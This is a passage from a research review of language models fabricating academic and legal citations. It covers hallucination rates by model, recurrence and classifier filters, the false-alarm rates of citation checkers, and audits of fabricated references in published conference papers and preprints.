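| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 69,557 | 41.7% | 17.4% |

With either threshold, GPT-5 mini did best and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5.

The prompts for open requests told the models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also to list at least eight. Under the stricter threshold, the models hallucinated 74.1% of references when asked for recent advances and 55.0% when asked for the most influential papers. Naser didn't test these prompts without the confidence instruction, so its effect is unknown. Both rates are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, probably because the overall rate includes a task in which the models chose five papers from a list they were given.

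#### No citations when none were requested

Naser's control prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses. Naser concludes that models do not cite spontaneously and that fabrication comes from the request for citations, but the result shows only that the models followed this instruction. When Naboulsi asked a plain question that neither requested nor prohibited citations, 67.7% of answers included them. A user who doesn't need references can apparently avoid invented ones by telling the model not to give any.

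#### References that recur

Naser gave each model every prompt three times. References that appeared in at least two runs were accurate 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared only once. Accuracy also rose with the number of models that supplied a title, from 16.5% for one model to 87.4% for two and 95.6% for three or more.

A well-known paper is likely to come up again because the model has learned its details, while an invented title is less likely to recur because many others would be equally plausible. Niimi's finding that recall improves with a paper's citation count fits this explanation. It also means that these filters favour famous papers and probably remove many real but obscure ones. Naser does not report how many real references they discard.

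"Accurate" here means a score of at least 80, so the other 71.4% were not necessarily invented. A model that garbles a real title produces a new one, which is unlikely to recur and may score below 80. Naser doesn't say whether these figures exclude the task with supplied lists, where papers would recur simply because the models chose from the same lists.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models are closely related. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs shared 15% to 25%. Even unrelated models can invent the same thing, as Churilov's 104 shared package names show.

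#### A classifier that reads only the reference

Naser also trained a classifier to separate real references from hallucinated ones without looking anything up. It used 27 features of the text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Hallucinated references tended to list fewer authors, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones.

The classifier's AUROC was 0.876 (0.5 is no better than guessing). Its accuracy was 79.1%, and always answering "real" would have scored 58.3%. When Naser tested it on models left out of its training, the average AUROC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini.

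These scores also depend on the threshold of 80. Because most of the "hallucinated" examples were probably real papers with wrong details, the classifier may have learned to detect incomplete or garbled references more than invented ones.

### How checkers fail

Index lookup alone can be very inaccurate. When Naboulsi compared his lookup with his own blind labels for 50 citations, the two agreed on only 46% of them. Adding a model with web search raised agreement to 96%. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a checker that called every citation real would have scored 88%. The combined check beat that by only four citations, which could be due to chance.

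Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations from a different set of models, chosen to include more fabrications. On this harder sample, the combined check was right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "real", and it caught 78% of the fabrications. When the searching model overruled the index and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases, but 12 of the 60 citations it called fabricated were false alarms. Naboulsi did all the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with him.

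When a model checks citations by searching, its verdicts can also shift over time. During Naboulsi's run, the share of citations that the model classified as fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations hardly changed. He could not establish why. When he later had 500 of the citations rechecked with identical prompts, about one in six verdicts changed.

The model also left some citations unverified, especially in medicine, because some publishers' websites blocked its access. For court cases, it often stopped after one search, which may confirm that a case with that name exists but not that the volume and page number are right.

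References that a check can't confirm also cause errors. In the audit by Zhao, Tang and Qian, "existing" labels were right 97% of the time and "fabricated" labels 88%, but 16 of the 35 "unresolved" references were fabricated. *CiteCheck* (2026) tells the searching models it uses for comparison to "Treat unverifiable citations as fabrications", which would mislabel a real paper that is hard to find online.

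Checkers may also do much worse on real cases than on generated ones. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a system that combines web evidence, a scholarly search and a final judgement. According to Rao and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 97% on generated test cases to 90% on real-world ones, and GPT-5.2's F1 score as a checker fell from 96% to 33%.

### Asking the writer to check

The snowballing experiments and Li and Gao's confirmation step, both described earlier, suggest that a model can recognise many of its own errors when asked about them separately. A user can check prose this way by turning each factual claim into a question and putting it to the model without showing the original answer. The model can still repeat a mistake if it has learned the wrong fact.

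The closest recent evidence on references comes from *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which showed twelve models one reference at a time and asked them to judge it without searching. The models had not generated these references themselves. A model may find its own fabrications harder to detect because it still lacks the knowledge that would have prevented them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 91.6% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real ones. DeepSeek V3.2 detected almost as many, 91.1%, but wrongly flagged 70.2% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5.0% of the real ones but missed more than half of the fabricated ones.

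Most of the real references were papers from major machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which the models could have learned about in training. Most models flagged too many real papers from after their training cutoff as fabricated. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced these false alarms, but mainly by making it abstain.

Database access raised GPT-5.1's detection rate from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised the model's false-alarm rate from 41.1% to 47.8%. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned no match.

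These results also depend on the definition of a hallucinated reference. When Kim and colleagues changed how they counted real works with wrong details, a different checker ranked first.

### False alarms in a list of 50 references

Suppose a list has 50 references, of which 5 are fabricated and 45 are real. The share of a checker's flags that are right is:

correct flags ÷ all flags = (5 × detection rate) ÷ (5 × detection rate + 45 × false-alarm rate)

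For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without search, this gives 4.6 ÷ (4.6 + 7.2), or 39%. The check would find nearly all the fabrications, but most of its roughly 12 flags would be on real papers.

The next table applies the same calculation to other checkers. RefChecker's rates come from *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), which tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. The other rates come from Kim and colleagues.

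| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Fabricated references flagged, of 5 | Real references flagged, of 45 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 47.6% | 5.0% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 91.6% | 16.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.8 | 21.5 | 18% |
| RefChecker | 97.0% | 50.7% | 4.8 | 22.8 | 18% |
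| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 5.0 | 1.7 | 75% |

Deleting everything RefChecker flagged would remove about half of the real references along with the fabricated ones. Badalova and Mayr blame such errors partly on software that misreads reference lists in PDFs and on gaps in the databases. Their test also counted real works with wrong details as problematic, so RefChecker's rates are not directly comparable with the others.

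The last row shows a two-stage check. A rule-based program settles the clear cases, and the model judges only the uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside their benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

False alarms matter even more when fabrications are rare. If only one of the 50 references were fabricated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still flag about eight real ones, and only about one flag in ten would be right.

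### What reached publication and the courts

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from three leading natural language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Index matching flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers. They checked these by hand and confirmed fabricated references in 295, or 10% of the flagged papers. The number of papers with confirmed fabrications rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and 154 of the 275 came from one conference, EMNLP 2025.

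Papers with several flagged references were much more likely to contain a confirmed fabrication than papers with one. The share was 5% for papers with one flagged reference, 61% for those with four, and 100% for the ten papers with nine or more. The total is a lower bound, because the search focused on references that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv.

Other conferences have found the same problem:

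- The company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, as Kim and colleagues report.
- Final checks at ACL 2026, another language-processing conference, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers, according to Badalova and Mayr.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education. Its manual review confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. At the field's SIGCSE symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

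The largest counts are still those given earlier, from the *Lancet* audit and the 2025 estimate for four collections. A few papers contain many fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues mention an article on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. But Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who made the 2025 estimate, found that most of the increase came from papers with only a few bad references, which reviewers can easily miss.

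An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent citations passed arXiv's moderation, which does not systematically check references. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the nonexistent citations remained in the published versions.

Published fabrications can also enter the indexes that checkers rely on. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar had an entry for a nonexistent paper on attacking language models, and that other papers had cited it. An author could copy such a reference without using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that such entries have become more common since 2024.

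There seems to be no comparable audit of court filings. Charlotin's database of 1,455 entries lists only court decisions, so it misses any fabrication that nobody noticed. It also can't be used to estimate what share of filings contain fabrications, because it doesn't count filings without a known problem.
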